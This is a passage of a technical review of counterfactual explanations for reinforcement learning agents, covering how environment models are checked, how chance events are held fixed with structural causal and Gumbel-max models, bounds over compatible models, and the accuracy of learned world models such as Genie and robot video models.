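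In the Lorenz experiment, the reconstruction of what happened was accurate in all three cases, even the one where the counterfactual failed after ten steps. A good fit to the factual trajectory therefore did not show that the counterfactual was reliable.

Sometimes the logs contain no information about the alternative action. Suppose two traffic models predict the same consequences of changing lanes, but one predicts a safe journey after staying in lane and the other predicts a collision. If every car in the logs changed lanes, both models match the logs equally well. Dann and colleagues point out more generally that a model can reproduce the trajectories of one policy without recovering the transitions in states that the policy rarely visits. Setting aside some of the logs as a test set doesn't help, since those journeys come from the same policy.

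Better evidence comes from deliberately varying the agent's actions. Suppose a driverless car chooses at random between staying in its lane and changing lanes in 1% of the encounters where both are safe. Over 10,000 such encounters, that produces about 50 cases of staying, which don't differ systematically from the randomised lane changes in traffic density or other conditions. The analyst can use these cases to train the model or to check it. This works only for actions that are safe enough to try, so it provides no data on a manoeuvre that would probably cause a crash.

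The analyst can also keep a whole type of intervention out of training, such as all journeys in which a human driver took over and kept the lane, and then have the model predict how those journeys went. This tests whether the model can predict the outcome of an action it has not seen in that situation, which is close to what a counterfactual requires. The most relevant score is the error in the predicted difference in outcome between actions, since a model can predict typical journey times well and still get the effect of a lane change wrong. Dann and colleagues suggest reporting the largest error in predicted return over a set of policies kept out of training, along with accuracy over one step and over short trajectories.

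When no new data are available, comparing several models can at least show that the existing data leave the answer open. Suppose five models predict that changing lanes saved 12, 10, 9, 8 and 6 seconds. The average is nine, and all five predict that changing lanes was faster. If they instead predict savings of 21, 15, 9, 2 and −2 seconds, the average is still nine, but one model predicts that staying in lane would have been faster. An explanation should therefore report the range as well as the average. Running each model more times won't narrow that range much, because repeated runs average out chance events but not errors in the model.

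Small groups of models may miss some of the uncertainty. When Ni and colleagues reduced their group from 100 models to five, their agents' average score fell from 80.1 to 65.9 on a set of 12 movement tasks. Even the models in a large group can all make the same wrong prediction if they lack the same variable, such as the traffic density in the example above. Close agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than correctly predicting the result of a real intervention.

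### When the right order is enough

The explanation given to the passenger can be correct even if the simulated journey times are wrong. "To get there sooner" is true if changing lanes was faster by any amount, so the model only has to put the two outcomes in the right order. The predicted gap between the journey times equals the true gap plus the difference between the two errors, so even large errors preserve the order if they are similar enough that their difference doesn't reverse the true gap.

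The reply works best when the branches are short, the true gap is wide and the same mistakes affect both actions. A model can also leave out anything that doesn't affect the return. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the picture poorly but can predict the return of every policy perfectly.

A contrastive explanation often compares the best action with a worse one, so a model that is accurate only for the best policy is not enough. Dann and colleagues note that two environments can have the same best possible return but entirely different sets of good policies. Even if the model identifies the best action, it may assign arbitrary returns to the worse ones. A lack of data on the actions an agent avoids causes the same problem, because the model may predict the chosen action well and the alternative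 badly. The errors in the two predictions are then unlikely to cancel.

Many explanations also include more than which action was better. A model must get the size of the time difference right to support "Changing lanes saved nine seconds", and it must predict the right events to support "Changing lanes was faster because another vehicle would have merged in front". A model that wrongly predicts a breakdown in the original lane would also correctly conclude that changing lanes was faster, but the passenger would get the wrong reason.

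## Holding chance events fixed across the two branches

A simulation can start in the right state and use the right probabilities but still not show what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose a doctor treats a patient, the patient recovers, and his family asks whether he would have recovered anyway. An analyst with a perfect model of the disease could simulate the case a thousand times from the day of the decision, with the treatment withheld. That would give the recovery rate of untreated patients who began in the same recorded condition. But this patient's recovery is evidence about him in particular. He may have had a mild infection or a strong immune system, and either would probably have helped him without treatment too.

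Simulating the future again resamples all of these unrecorded factors, whereas asking what would have happened with the same chance events means keeping them as they were and changing only the treatment.

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, search for insulin doses that would have controlled a diabetic patient's blood glucose better, while changing the original doses as little as possible. Every alternative starts in the same state as the recorded trajectory, and the simulator generates its future afresh. If that future depends on chance, an alternative can earn more reward because of better doses or better luck. One of their measures counts a recorded trajectory as a success if at least one of a fixed number of alternatives earns more reward. With enough alternatives, luck alone could produce a success even if the doses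 stayed the same.

### Inferring the luck from the record

A structural causal model describes each step of the environment as s′ = f(s, a, u), where f is a fixed function and u, the exogenous noise, represents all the chance events of that step. The state s, the action a and the noise u together determine the next state s′. In the treatment example, a is the choice to treat or not, s′ is whether the patient recovers, and u is everything relevant about him that the recorded state leaves out.

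With such a model, the analyst can answer the family's question in three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise. Keep only the values of u for which f(s, a, u) gives the recorded outcome, and weight them by how likely they are.
2. Change the action, leaving the noise alone.
3. Predict again by applying f to the new action and the inferred noise.

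For a longer trajectory, the analyst infers the noise separately for each time step. The counterfactual trajectory then matches the record until the first changed action. If several values of the noise u fit the record, the analyst can only give probabilities for the counterfactual outcomes.

### Why correct probabilities do not settle the answer

Suppose patients in this condition recover with probability 0.7 if treated and 0.5 if not. Each patient belongs to one of four types, depending on whether they would recover with treatment and whether they would recover without it. The table shows two ways of dividing 100 patients among the types.

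| Type of patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50 | 20 |
| Recovers only with treatment | 20 | 50 |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0 | 30 |
| Never recovers | 30 | 0 |

In both models, 70 patients recover with treatment and 50 without. The family's patient is one of the 70, and he would have recovered without treatment only if he belongs to the first type. The probability that he does is 50/70 (0.71) in model A and 20/70 (0.29) in model B.

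No other division can give an answer outside this range. The first type contains at most 50 patients, because only 50 recover without treatment. It also contains at least 20. Only 30 patients do not recover with treatment, so at least 20 of the 50 who recover without it must also recover with it. In general, if the recorded outcome has probability p under the action taken and q under the other action, the answer lies between max(0, p + q − 1)/p and min(p, q)/p.

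Even a clinical trial of unlimited size could not show which of the two models is correct, because it never observes the same patient both with and without treatment. Rerunning the simulation with new random draws gives a 0.5 probability that the patient would have recovered without treatment, which is right only if that outcome is independent of the patient's recovery with treatment.

### The Gumbel-max model

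When a chance event has more than two possible outcomes, the counterfactual answer can depend on the arbitrary order in which a program lists them. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the recorded action and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. For either action, a program can divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals of these lengths, draw one random number, and choose the outcome whose interval contains it.

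Suppose the second outcome occurred, so the number lay between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, the same number gives the third outcome if the program lists the outcomes in order, but the fourth if it lists the fourth before the third. Getting the third outcome is odd, because the alternative action made it less likely and left the probability of the second unchanged.

Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, the counterfactual outcome can be another outcome j only if the change of action multiplied j's probability by a larger factor than i's. In the example, the change multiplies the four probabilities by 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5, so the result could only have stayed at the second outcome or moved to the fourth.

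Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. For each possible next state j, it draws a random number g_j from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, and the next state is the one with the highest total:

s′ = argmax_j [log P(j | s, a) + g_j]

This reproduces the transition probabilities exactly. To infer the noise, the analyst draws many sets of these random numbers and keeps those in which the recorded state wins. The analyst then substitutes the probabilities for the other action and finds the new winner in each set. Because the random numbers stay the same, another state can overtake the recorded one only if the change of action multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the recorded state's. In the four-outcome example, the second outcome remains with probability 0.77 and the fourth replaces it with probability 0.23.

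When there are only two outcomes and two actions, stability implies an older assumption called monotonicity, under which an action that makes an outcome more likely overall never prevents that outcome in an individual case. Under this assumption, nobody in the treatment example recovers only without treatment, so model A is correct and the answer is 0.71. Monotonicity may be reasonable for a mild drug, but it is false for an operation that cures many patients and kills a few who would otherwise have lived. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot distinguish their mechanism from any other with the same probabilities.

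Holding chance events fixed does not correct a faulty environment model. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and learned a model from the records after hiding the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. Under this model, a new treatment policy looked better than the original, but it was actually worse. In about 10% of the cases, the model predicted that a patient who had died would most likely have lived under the new policy. For one of these patients, all five counterfactual trajectories ended in discharge, although the new policy would have stopped treatment while his glucose was dangerously low. Examining individual cases revealed the fault, which was not visible in the average.

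### Searching for a better sequence of actions

A user may want to know which few decisions would have led to a better result. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) search for the best alternative sequence of actions that differs from the recorded one in at most k actions. They use the Gumbel-max model to estimate how likely each next state would have been at every step, given what actually happened.

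The search works backwards from the end of the record. For each state s, number of remaining steps r and number of remaining changes c, it calculates h(s, r, c), the highest average reward still obtainable. Repeating the recorded action leaves c unchanged, and taking another action reduces it by one. For each option, the algorithm adds the immediate reward to the average value of the states that may follow, using the results already calculated for r − 1 steps. It keeps the option with the highest total.

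The number of calculations grows in proportion to n²mTk, where n is the number of states, m the number of actions, T the length of the record and k the number of changes. For five states, 11 actions, 20 steps and three changes, this product is 16,500, whereas there are 1.14 million ways to change exactly three actions in such a record. The result is a policy instead of a single sequence of actions, because the record rarely determines the noise completely and the best second change may depend on the effect of the first.

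Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to 73 patients who had received 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the theme of the session. Changing the themes of up to three sessions improved the average outcome by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients, so the researchers conclude that most therapists' choices were close to optimal.

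For one patient, the predicted improvement was 9.5%. The alternatives mostly replaced sessions on changing patterns of thought with sessions on becoming more active, starting when the depression worsened. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because changing patterns of thought is very difficult when symptoms are severe. Her judgement supports the recommendation for patients of this kind, but it cannot confirm what would have happened to this one. The data are also limited, with at most 1,460 sessions covering 55 combinations of severity and theme. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the causal model.

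### Bounds over every compatible model

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities that any compatible causal model allows, rather than committing to one model. A direct calculation would have to consider every way of assigning a next state to each combination of state and action. The treatment example has four such assignments, which are the types in the table, and the therapy example has 5⁵⁵, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Lally and colleagues prove that short formulas give the same bounds. Constructing the counterfactual probabilities with these formulas was 4 to 251 times faster than with the Gumbel-max model.

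Without further assumptions, the formulas give the range of 0.29 to 0.71 derived above. Ranges this wide compound over many steps, so Lally and colleagues add stability and a monotonicity condition of their own. Under this condition, an observed outcome must be at least as likely in the counterfactual as in a fresh run, and an outcome that could have occurred but did not must be no more likely. The Gumbel-max model can break the second rule. In one small example, it raises the probability of an unobserved outcome from 0.6 to 0.65.

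For the treated patient, these assumptions narrow the range to between 0.5 and 0.71. A range remains, rather than the single value 0.71, because Lally and colleagues apply stability only to the recorded transition. Oberst and Sontag's version also covers patients who failed to recover with treatment, and so excludes anyone the treatment harmed.

The bounds allow a search for the policy with the best guaranteed result. At every step, the search uses the least favourable probabilities within the bounds and selects the action that does best under them. Lally and colleagues compared this cautious policy with one based on the Gumbel-max model, using 100 recorded trajectories in each of five environments. The table shows the average width of the bounds and each policy's average reward in the worst case the bounds allow.

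| Environment | Width of the bounds | Cautious policy | Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with little randomness | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid world with much randomness | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Aircraft control | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

The cautious policy was bound to do best in this comparison because it maximises the quantity in the table. The informative result is the size of the gap, which shows how badly an explanation can go wrong if it relies on the wrong causal model. In other tests, which averaged over compatible models, the Gumbel-max policy sometimes did better.

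A cautious policy also favours the recorded decisions, because the outcome of repeating a recorded action in the recorded state is certain, while the outcomes of other actions may have wide bounds. In the more random grid world, the cautious policy kept to the recorded path unless it could guarantee an improvement. The agent may therefore have chosen badly even when the policy recommends no change, because there may be no change that helps under every compatible model.

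In practice, the transition probabilities are uncertain too. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, extend the bounds to probabilities estimated from data. In one test, they estimated how much a better policy would have earned on 100 recorded paths through a grid world, where its true average reward was 333. The average bounds were 183 to 398 with 10,000 paths of training data and 241 to 389 with a million. Even with the exact probabilities, they were 249 to 387, because the remaining uncertainty is about the causal model, and more data can't remove it.

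They also looked for the fewest action changes that would guarantee a given result. On a path that ended in a fire, one change avoided the fire in most cases, but the agent then never reached its goal. With two changes, it reached the goal in over 60% of cases. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were needed, so someone relying on its explanations may blame one decision when changing it would not reliably have helped.

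### How the record loses its influence

As a counterfactual trajectory moves away from the factual one, the record may stop providing information about it. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines the record's influence as how much it changes the counterfactual probabilities. When there is no influence, those probabilities equal the ordinary transition probabilities, and the analyst is again simulating the future with newly sampled chance events.

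In the Gumbel-max model, the recorded step gives no information about the counterfactual one when the two have no possible next states in common. Each possible state has its own random number, and the recorded transition gives no information about the numbers of states that were impossible at the time. If a driverless car had taken another exit, for example, the record of its actual road would soon be no help in predicting the traffic it would have met.

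Other causal models can still link the outcomes on the two roads. When the possible next states do not overlap, the assumptions of Lally and colleagues don't narrow the bounds. If the recorded transition has probability 0.7 and the counterfactual one 0.5, the counterfactual probability given the recorded outcome can be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71, and the Gumbel-max model gives 0.5. That value can be plainly wrong. If it began to rain on the recorded journey, it would have rained on the other road as well, but a model that treats "raining on the first road" and "raining on the second road" as unrelated states will draw the weather again. The analyst can prevent this by giving the weather its own noise variable.

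*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* proposes searching only counterfactuals that the record still influences. The strictest version requires influence at every step, which can leave very few alternatives; in a small example, only the recorded path and one other remain. The looser version, k-step influence, requires some k-step path from the current state and action to pass through at least one state that the record influences. A larger k allows more alternatives, but more of each trajectory may describe what usually happens instead of what would have happened on that occasion.

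### Inferring a hidden fact from behaviour

The noise can also include a lasting fact that nobody recorded, such as another driver's destination. Déletang and colleagues give an example with two identical rooms, each containing a red and a green reward. One gate opens at random, and the agent enters that room and takes one reward. Suppose an unknown agent takes the red reward when the left gate is open. The counterfactual question is whether it would have taken the red reward if the right gate had opened.

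With access to the agent, the experimenters could reset the episode, open the other gate and watch what the agent did. To estimate this without access, they trained one agent to prefer red and another to prefer green, and measured how reliably each followed its preference. They assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. Seeing it take the red reward raised the probability that it preferred red from 0.5 to 0.996, and the probability that it would have taken red in the other room was 0.992. The second figure is slightly lower because the calculation carries over the agent's type but allows for a new rare mistake in the other room.

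The answer depends on which types of agent the experimenters consider possible. Suppose a third, equally likely type always takes red on the left and green on the right. The same observation would fit two types equally well, and the probability of red in the right-hand room would fall to about 0.5. Déletang and colleagues warn that such claims have no meaningful basis without a suitable population for comparison. Similarly, when a driver cuts in ahead of a driverless car, the analyst can infer the driver's goal only by making assumptions about which goals drivers have and how they pursue them.

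### Why reusing the seed is not enough

In a simulated environment, giving both branches the same random seed does not always remove the need for the inference. Déletang and colleagues use a shared seed in their description of an ideal simulator, but many programs take random numbers from a single sequence whenever they need one, and a changed action can change how many they need. In the table's invented example, the driverless car changed lanes in the recorded run and keeps its lane in the other.

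| Random number | Use in the recorded run | Use when the car keeps its lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | Reaction of the driver ahead | Reaction of the driver ahead |
| 0.84 | Whether a pedestrian crosses | Reaction of the driver behind |
| 0.12 | Length of the next red light | Whether a pedestrian crosses |
| 0.67 | Next event | Length of the next red light |

When the car keeps its lane, the driver behind reacts, which uses one extra random number, so every later event receives a different number than it did in the recorded run. A pedestrian who crosses when her number is below 0.2 might then stay on the pavement in the recorded run but step into the road in the other. The explanation would report that keeping the lane would have led to a delay at the crossing, although the car's lane had no effect on her. Restoring the random-number generator exactly at the branch point doesn't help, because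 the mismatch starts after that point, when the driver reacts.

A programmer can keep extra random draws for one driver from changing the random numbers everyone else gets. One way is to give each source of chance its own sequence. Another is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label such as "pedestrian 3, step 120". To test this, the analyst can force an action that could not affect some distant event and check that the event stays the same.

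Even when both branches use the same random number for each chance event, the way the program turns those numbers into outcomes amounts to a causal model. In Oberst and Sontag's four-outcome example, listing the outcomes in a different order changed the counterfactual without changing any probability. The program's answer is correct by definition if the question is about the simulated world itself, but if the simulation represents a real road or patient, the order of a list in the code is not evidence about what would have happened in reality.

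### Which explanations need fixed luck

Chance events must be held fixed to answer questions about why a particular outcome occurred, such as whether the treatment saved this patient or whether a crash would have happened if the car had braked. Oberst and Sontag compare such questions to medical malpractice cases, where the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach in the standard of care.

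To explain why an agent chose an action, the analyst usually needs to average over chance events instead of holding them fixed. When the driverless car changed lanes, it could not know whether the next traffic light would be red, so it can only have acted on what it expected. If the car would have caught a green light by keeping its lane, changing lanes delayed the passenger that day but may still have been the right decision. Tsirtsis and colleagues likewise note of their own method that actions chosen by an optimal policy can look suboptimal in retrospect.

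Averages are also enough for comparing two policies or reporting how much time lane changes usually save, and the choice between compatible causal models then makes no difference. Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging the counterfactual results over all the recorded trajectories gives the ordinary expected result of the new policy. In model A, 71% of the 70 treated patients who recovered (50 patients) would have recovered without treatment, and none of the other 30 would have. In model B, 29% of the 70 (20 patients) and all of the other 30 would have recovered without treatment, which also makes 50.

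Using the same chance events in both branches can still save computation when only the average matters. Kim and colleagues do this when training agents because independent branches mix the effect of an action with the effect of chance. Suppose journey times vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. Estimating the average difference between two actions with a standard error of one second takes 200 pairs of independent runs. If sharing chance events gives the paired journey times a correlation of 0.9, the same estimate takes 20 pairs.

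## Learned world models in place of a simulator

Most kitchens, warehouses and streets have no simulator. To branch from a moment in one of them, an analyst may have to use a world model, which learns from recordings how the environment responds to actions. A world model is also much easier to start in an unusual state than a conventional simulator is. But the starting point rarely contains everything that matters, so the model has to fill in the rest.

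### How a world model learns

A recording of an agent supplies many examples of a state x_i, an action a_i and the state x_{i+1} that followed. Training adjusts the model's parameters, ω, to minimise the loss

L_WM(ω) = Σ_i E[−log p_ω(x_{i+1} | x_i, a_i)]

where p_ω is the probability that the model gave to the state that actually followed, and E is an average over the recordings. A probability of 0.5 for that state adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Common actions dominate the average, so a rare one such as staying in the lane has little influence on the loss.

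When the state is an image, the model usually compresses it first. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses DreamerV3, which trains an agent together with its world model. An encoder turns each image into a short code z, and a second network updates a summary h of earlier codes and actions. During a rollout there are no new images, so the model estimates each next code from h alone. A decoder can turn the codes back into images, and two more networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

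Other models are built mainly to generate video. Kim and colleagues trained one on Chrome Dino that generates the next frame from the last eight frames and an action. Training used 1,000 recorded episodes of 150 decisions each and took two and a quarter hours on eight graphics cards.

### Starting from a picture

A world model that works with positions and speeds starts from a list of numbers, like a conventional simulator, and an analyst can enter inconsistent values just as easily. DreamerV3 starts from a code and a summary that it computes from images. Video models start from the images. In *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which studies world models as a way to evaluate robots, a rollout begins with one camera observation, an instruction and, optionally, the robot's own state. Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, needs only a written description. Parker-Holder and Fruchter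 (2025), in *Genie 3*, report that it then generates, at 24 frames per second, a world the user can move around in. The user can also type in changes while it runs, such as new weather or an extra object.

An analyst can therefore use almost any picture as a branch point. To put a motorcycle beside the driverless car, for example, the analyst can paint it into the picture without working out its tyre forces or its place in a queue of events.

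But one frame doesn't show how fast the motorcycle is going, and even several frames don't show where the rider wants to go, how slippery the road is or whether a lorry hides a cyclist. The model fills in these details based on what was typical in its training data, and may fill them in differently each time. If a cyclist emerges from behind the lorry in one branch but not in the other, the comparison mixes the effect of the action with that of an invented cyclist. Averaging over many rollouts helps only if the question is about the action's average effect, rather than its effect in this particular case.

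An edited state can contradict the world model's memory as well as the policy's. If the edit adds a motorcycle, for example, DreamerV3's summary h would still describe the road without it.

The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) built on Genie 3, generates camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. It can start from a recorded drive or from ordinary dashcam footage, and engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, the other road users or the weather. Waymo mentions a counterfactual use, finding out whether the car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding.

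The answer depends on what the other driver would have done. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that Genie 3 does not yet accurately model interactions between several independent agents. Waymo's version may do better, but Waymo calls the simulations realistic in its announcement without giving any measure of accuracy. There are probably few real recordings to check some of the scenes against, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

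### Typical failures

A video model uses the frames it has generated as input for the next ones, so errors accumulate. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, Genie 3's worlds remain largely consistent for several minutes, and its visual memory goes back as far as one minute. If a parked van has been out of view for longer than that, it may be missing or a different colour when the view returns to it.

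In *Genie 4 is now available*, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in November that Google was opening Genie 3's successor to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan. Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. The newspaper calls this double the previous limit, which fits Genie 3's one-minute memory better than the several minutes for which its scenes stayed consistent. Two minutes is long enough to simulate a lane change but not most journeys.

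A convincing video may still show the wrong response to an action. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, gave a model the actions from real robot videos and compared the generated videos with the originals. The arm moved much as it had in reality, but the model had difficulty generating realistic contact with objects. This weakness matters for explanations because the user usually wants to know what would have happened to an object, such as a cup, rather than to the arm.

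Errors about contact often favour the robot. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested world models on three tasks for a two-armed robot, with 240 action sequences from four policies. People judged from the generated videos whether the robot had succeeded, and the researchers compared these judgements with the results from a conventional simulator. For the baseline model, the best-fitting line was

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

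so a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. The excess was clearest for policies that seldom succeed, because the videos showed the robot completing the task after a failed grasp. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points and had almost no overall bias. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to stabilise long rollouts, both the improved model and its baseline still made the tasks easier than they were in reality.

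Suppose a robot lifts a cup by the rim and its owner asks why it didn't use the handle. If the handle would have slipped, the correct answer is that the robot avoided a failure. But if an overly optimistic learned model predicts that the handle would have worked, the explanation will make a sound decision look like a mistake or an arbitrary preference.

Even a setting that seems to affect only speed can reverse a comparison between policies. Many video models turn random noise into a picture over a number of sampling steps, and fewer steps take less time. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three robot policies on 17 tasks inside five world models. With two sampling steps, the policy Octo scored higher than OpenVLA in the models that had learned only to reconstruct images, although OpenVLA does better on the real robot. In the models that were also trained on how scenes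 change over time, the order matched the real robot's.

### What agreement with real robots shows

Robotics researchers usually check a world model by running several policies in it and comparing their success rates with those on real robots. *GigaWorld-1* defines agreement between the two sets of rates as their correlation. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which trains its model on failures as well as successes, reports a correlation of 0.983 with real robots. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose model learns from a robot's unsupervised play, reports 0.877, and *RoboScape* (2025) reports 0.953 against a conventional simulator.

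| Study | Policies compared | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboScape* | One policy at successive stages of training, on one lifting task | Conventional simulator | Pearson correlation 0.953 |
| *PlayWorld* | Policies with different designs, training data and tasks | Real robot, 20 trials per policy | Pearson correlation 0.877 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six general-purpose policies, 90 sessions each | Real robots | Pearson correlation 0.983 |
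| *DreamTrue* | Four policies on three tasks at two levels of difficulty | Conventional simulator | Rank correlation 0.937 |

These figures are limited evidence that the models can support explanations. A Pearson correlation measures how closely predicted and real success rates follow a straight line, so a model that added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate would still have a correlation of 1. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) acknowledges that predicted and real rates do not always match and recommends the models mainly for ranking policies.

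A success rate also doesn't show which attempts succeeded. If a robot succeeded in 45 of 90 real sessions, a model could predict success in only the other 45 and still get the rate right. Someone comparing policies may never notice the error, but every explanation of a single session would be wrong.

The highest correlation in the table comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, whose test is easier than predicting a counterfactual. Its model received the first image of each session and the actions the policy had taken in it. Those actions can reveal the outcome, because a robot that drops a block often reaches down for it again. If the robot never took the action being tested, there is no record of what it did next, so the policy has to choose its later actions from the images the model generates.

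The choice of policies matters too, because ranking a half-trained policy below a fully trained one, as in *RoboScape*, is easier than separating two good ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), another survey, warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a controller that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. Forcing a policy to take an action it avoids is a reliable way to reach new states.

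### Showing users the world the agent expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) had already combined explanations from learned world models with causal modelling. Unusually, Singh and colleagues tested their explanations on people.

Singh and colleagues argue that a forward rollout often shows users what they already know. Someone who asks why the robot didn't pick up the milk can guess what would have happened if it had. They don't know the circumstances in which the robot would have done so, which is the third counterfactual question in the first section. Singh and colleagues therefore train a reverse world model alongside the ordinary one. It learns from the same recordings in reverse order, so it predicts an earlier state from a later state and the action between them. Given the action the user wanted and the state it would have led to, the model generates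 a picture of the state that should have come before.

This training does not require the policy to choose the desired action in the generated state. The state and the action are linked only indirectly, because the recordings come from the agent's own training, where the states that precede an action tend to be ones in which the agent took it.

The study used a two-dimensional game in which an agent makes coffee from ingredients such as lava. Singh and colleagues trained agents in fixed layouts, then removed, moved or obstructed an object so that the agent failed or wasted time. Each of the 70 participants watched videos of four of these runs and saw four snapshots from each. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent had expected. To say what had changed, participants then chose one of four objects and one of four phrases, so a random guess had a one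 in sixteen chance of being correct.

| What had changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| An essential object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| An essential object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

All the differences were statistically significant. The group with generated pictures also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and spent about as long on each scenario (3.6 minutes against 3.7).

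The benefit is large, but the task suited the method unusually well. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained the agents on unchanging layouts so that they would fail when something moved. The reverse model was trained on the same layouts, so its pictures probably showed the kitchen as it was during training, and participants could find the answer by spotting the difference. A saved snapshot from training might have worked as well, but the study had no comparison group that received one. It also did not measure whether the agent would have behaved as desired in the generated states, or whether users learn anything from forward rollouts.

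Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse model depends on how well the agent and its forward model have been trained. They add that agents' world models tend to lose information about parts of the environment that don't matter to the policy. A user who asks about an action the agent never favours is asking about one of those parts.

### Editing a recorded outcome

The counterfactual world models of Kim and colleagues avoid some of the invention by taking a recorded transition as an extra input. Let o_i = (x̂_i, â_i, x̂_{i+1}) be the recorded state, action and next state. The loss becomes

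L_CWM(ω) = Σ_i E[−log p_ω(x_{i+1} | x_i, a_i, o_i)]

The formula differs from the ordinary loss only in o_i, but training with it requires different data. Each training example is a pair of transitions with the same chance events but generally different actions. The model receives one transition in full and learns to predict the outcome of the other.

Kim and colleagues assume that the right counterfactual model is one of |Ω| candidates, and prove two conditions under which editing is easier than predicting. Both conditions compare an upper bound on the error of editing with the smallest error that any ordinary model can guarantee when the distribution of chance events is unknown.

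- **Many possible chance events.** At step i, counting from zero, the chance events that a transition reveals must have at least 34(i + 1)(1 + log |Ω|) possible values, and there must be at least 34(1 + log |Ω|) training pairs.
- **Chance outweighs action.** Let A limit how far a change of action can move the next state when chance is fixed, and let E be the least distance between the average next states under two different chance events, whatever the action. The condition is E² > 48A²(3i + 4)(1 + log |Ω|).

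With 1,000 candidates and i = 0, the first condition requires about 270 possible chance events and 270 pairs, and the second requires E to be more than 39 times A. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so editing may be easier even well below these thresholds. The second condition is still hard to meet for explanations, because methods such as COViz look for the decisions where a different action changes the outcome most, which makes A large.

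Pairs with identical chance events seldom exist outside simulators, so Kim and colleagues also turn an ordinary diffusion model into a counterfactual one. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise step by step from a random pattern. If the steps add no further randomness, the initial pattern, the preceding frames and the action fully determine the picture, and the procedure can run backwards:

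1. Take a recorded next frame, with the frames and action that led to it, and reverse the steps to recover the noise pattern that would have produced it.
2. Keep that pattern and substitute the alternative action.
3. Run the steps forward to generate the edited frame.
4. Add the edited frame to the context, recover the noise from the following recorded frame, and repeat.

This method follows Pearl's steps of abduction, action and prediction, with a neural network in place of the known function f. The network can introduce error both when it infers the noise and when it generates the new frame. If the network's error is at most ε and the recovered noise reproduces the recorded frame to within ε_inv, the edited state is off by at most (1 + Λ)ε + Λε_inv, where Λ bounds the ratio of the noise's effect on the new outcome to its effect on the recorded one. When Λ is 1, the bound is 2ε + ε_inv.

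### Experiments in learning, not explaining

Kim and colleagues used the edited trajectories to train agents. For each recorded run, their algorithm generates three alternatives and adjusts the policy according to how the returns differ. The table compares this algorithm with a similar one that gets its alternatives from an ordinary world model. In the one-step task, the agent sees a number and should choose the same number, but random noise disturbs the result. In the delayed-reward task, the agent must work out which of several earlier choices led to each reward.

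| Task | Measure | Editing the record | Ordinary world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step choice, almost no noise | Variance of the learning signal | 70.6 | 70.5 |
| One-step choice, heavy noise | Variance of the learning signal | 5,987 | 265,281 |
| Chrome Dino | Obstacles hit | 3.8% | 7.9% |
| Delayed rewards | Success rate | 99.99% | 93.6% |

As the theory predicts, editing has no advantage when chance plays almost no role and a very large advantage when chance dominates. The game result is less clear because, with the ordinary model, the share of obstacles hit varied so much between the 15 training runs (a standard deviation of 14 percentage points) that a few bad runs could account for the difference. PPO, a standard algorithm that uses no counterfactuals, hit 3.3% of the obstacles.

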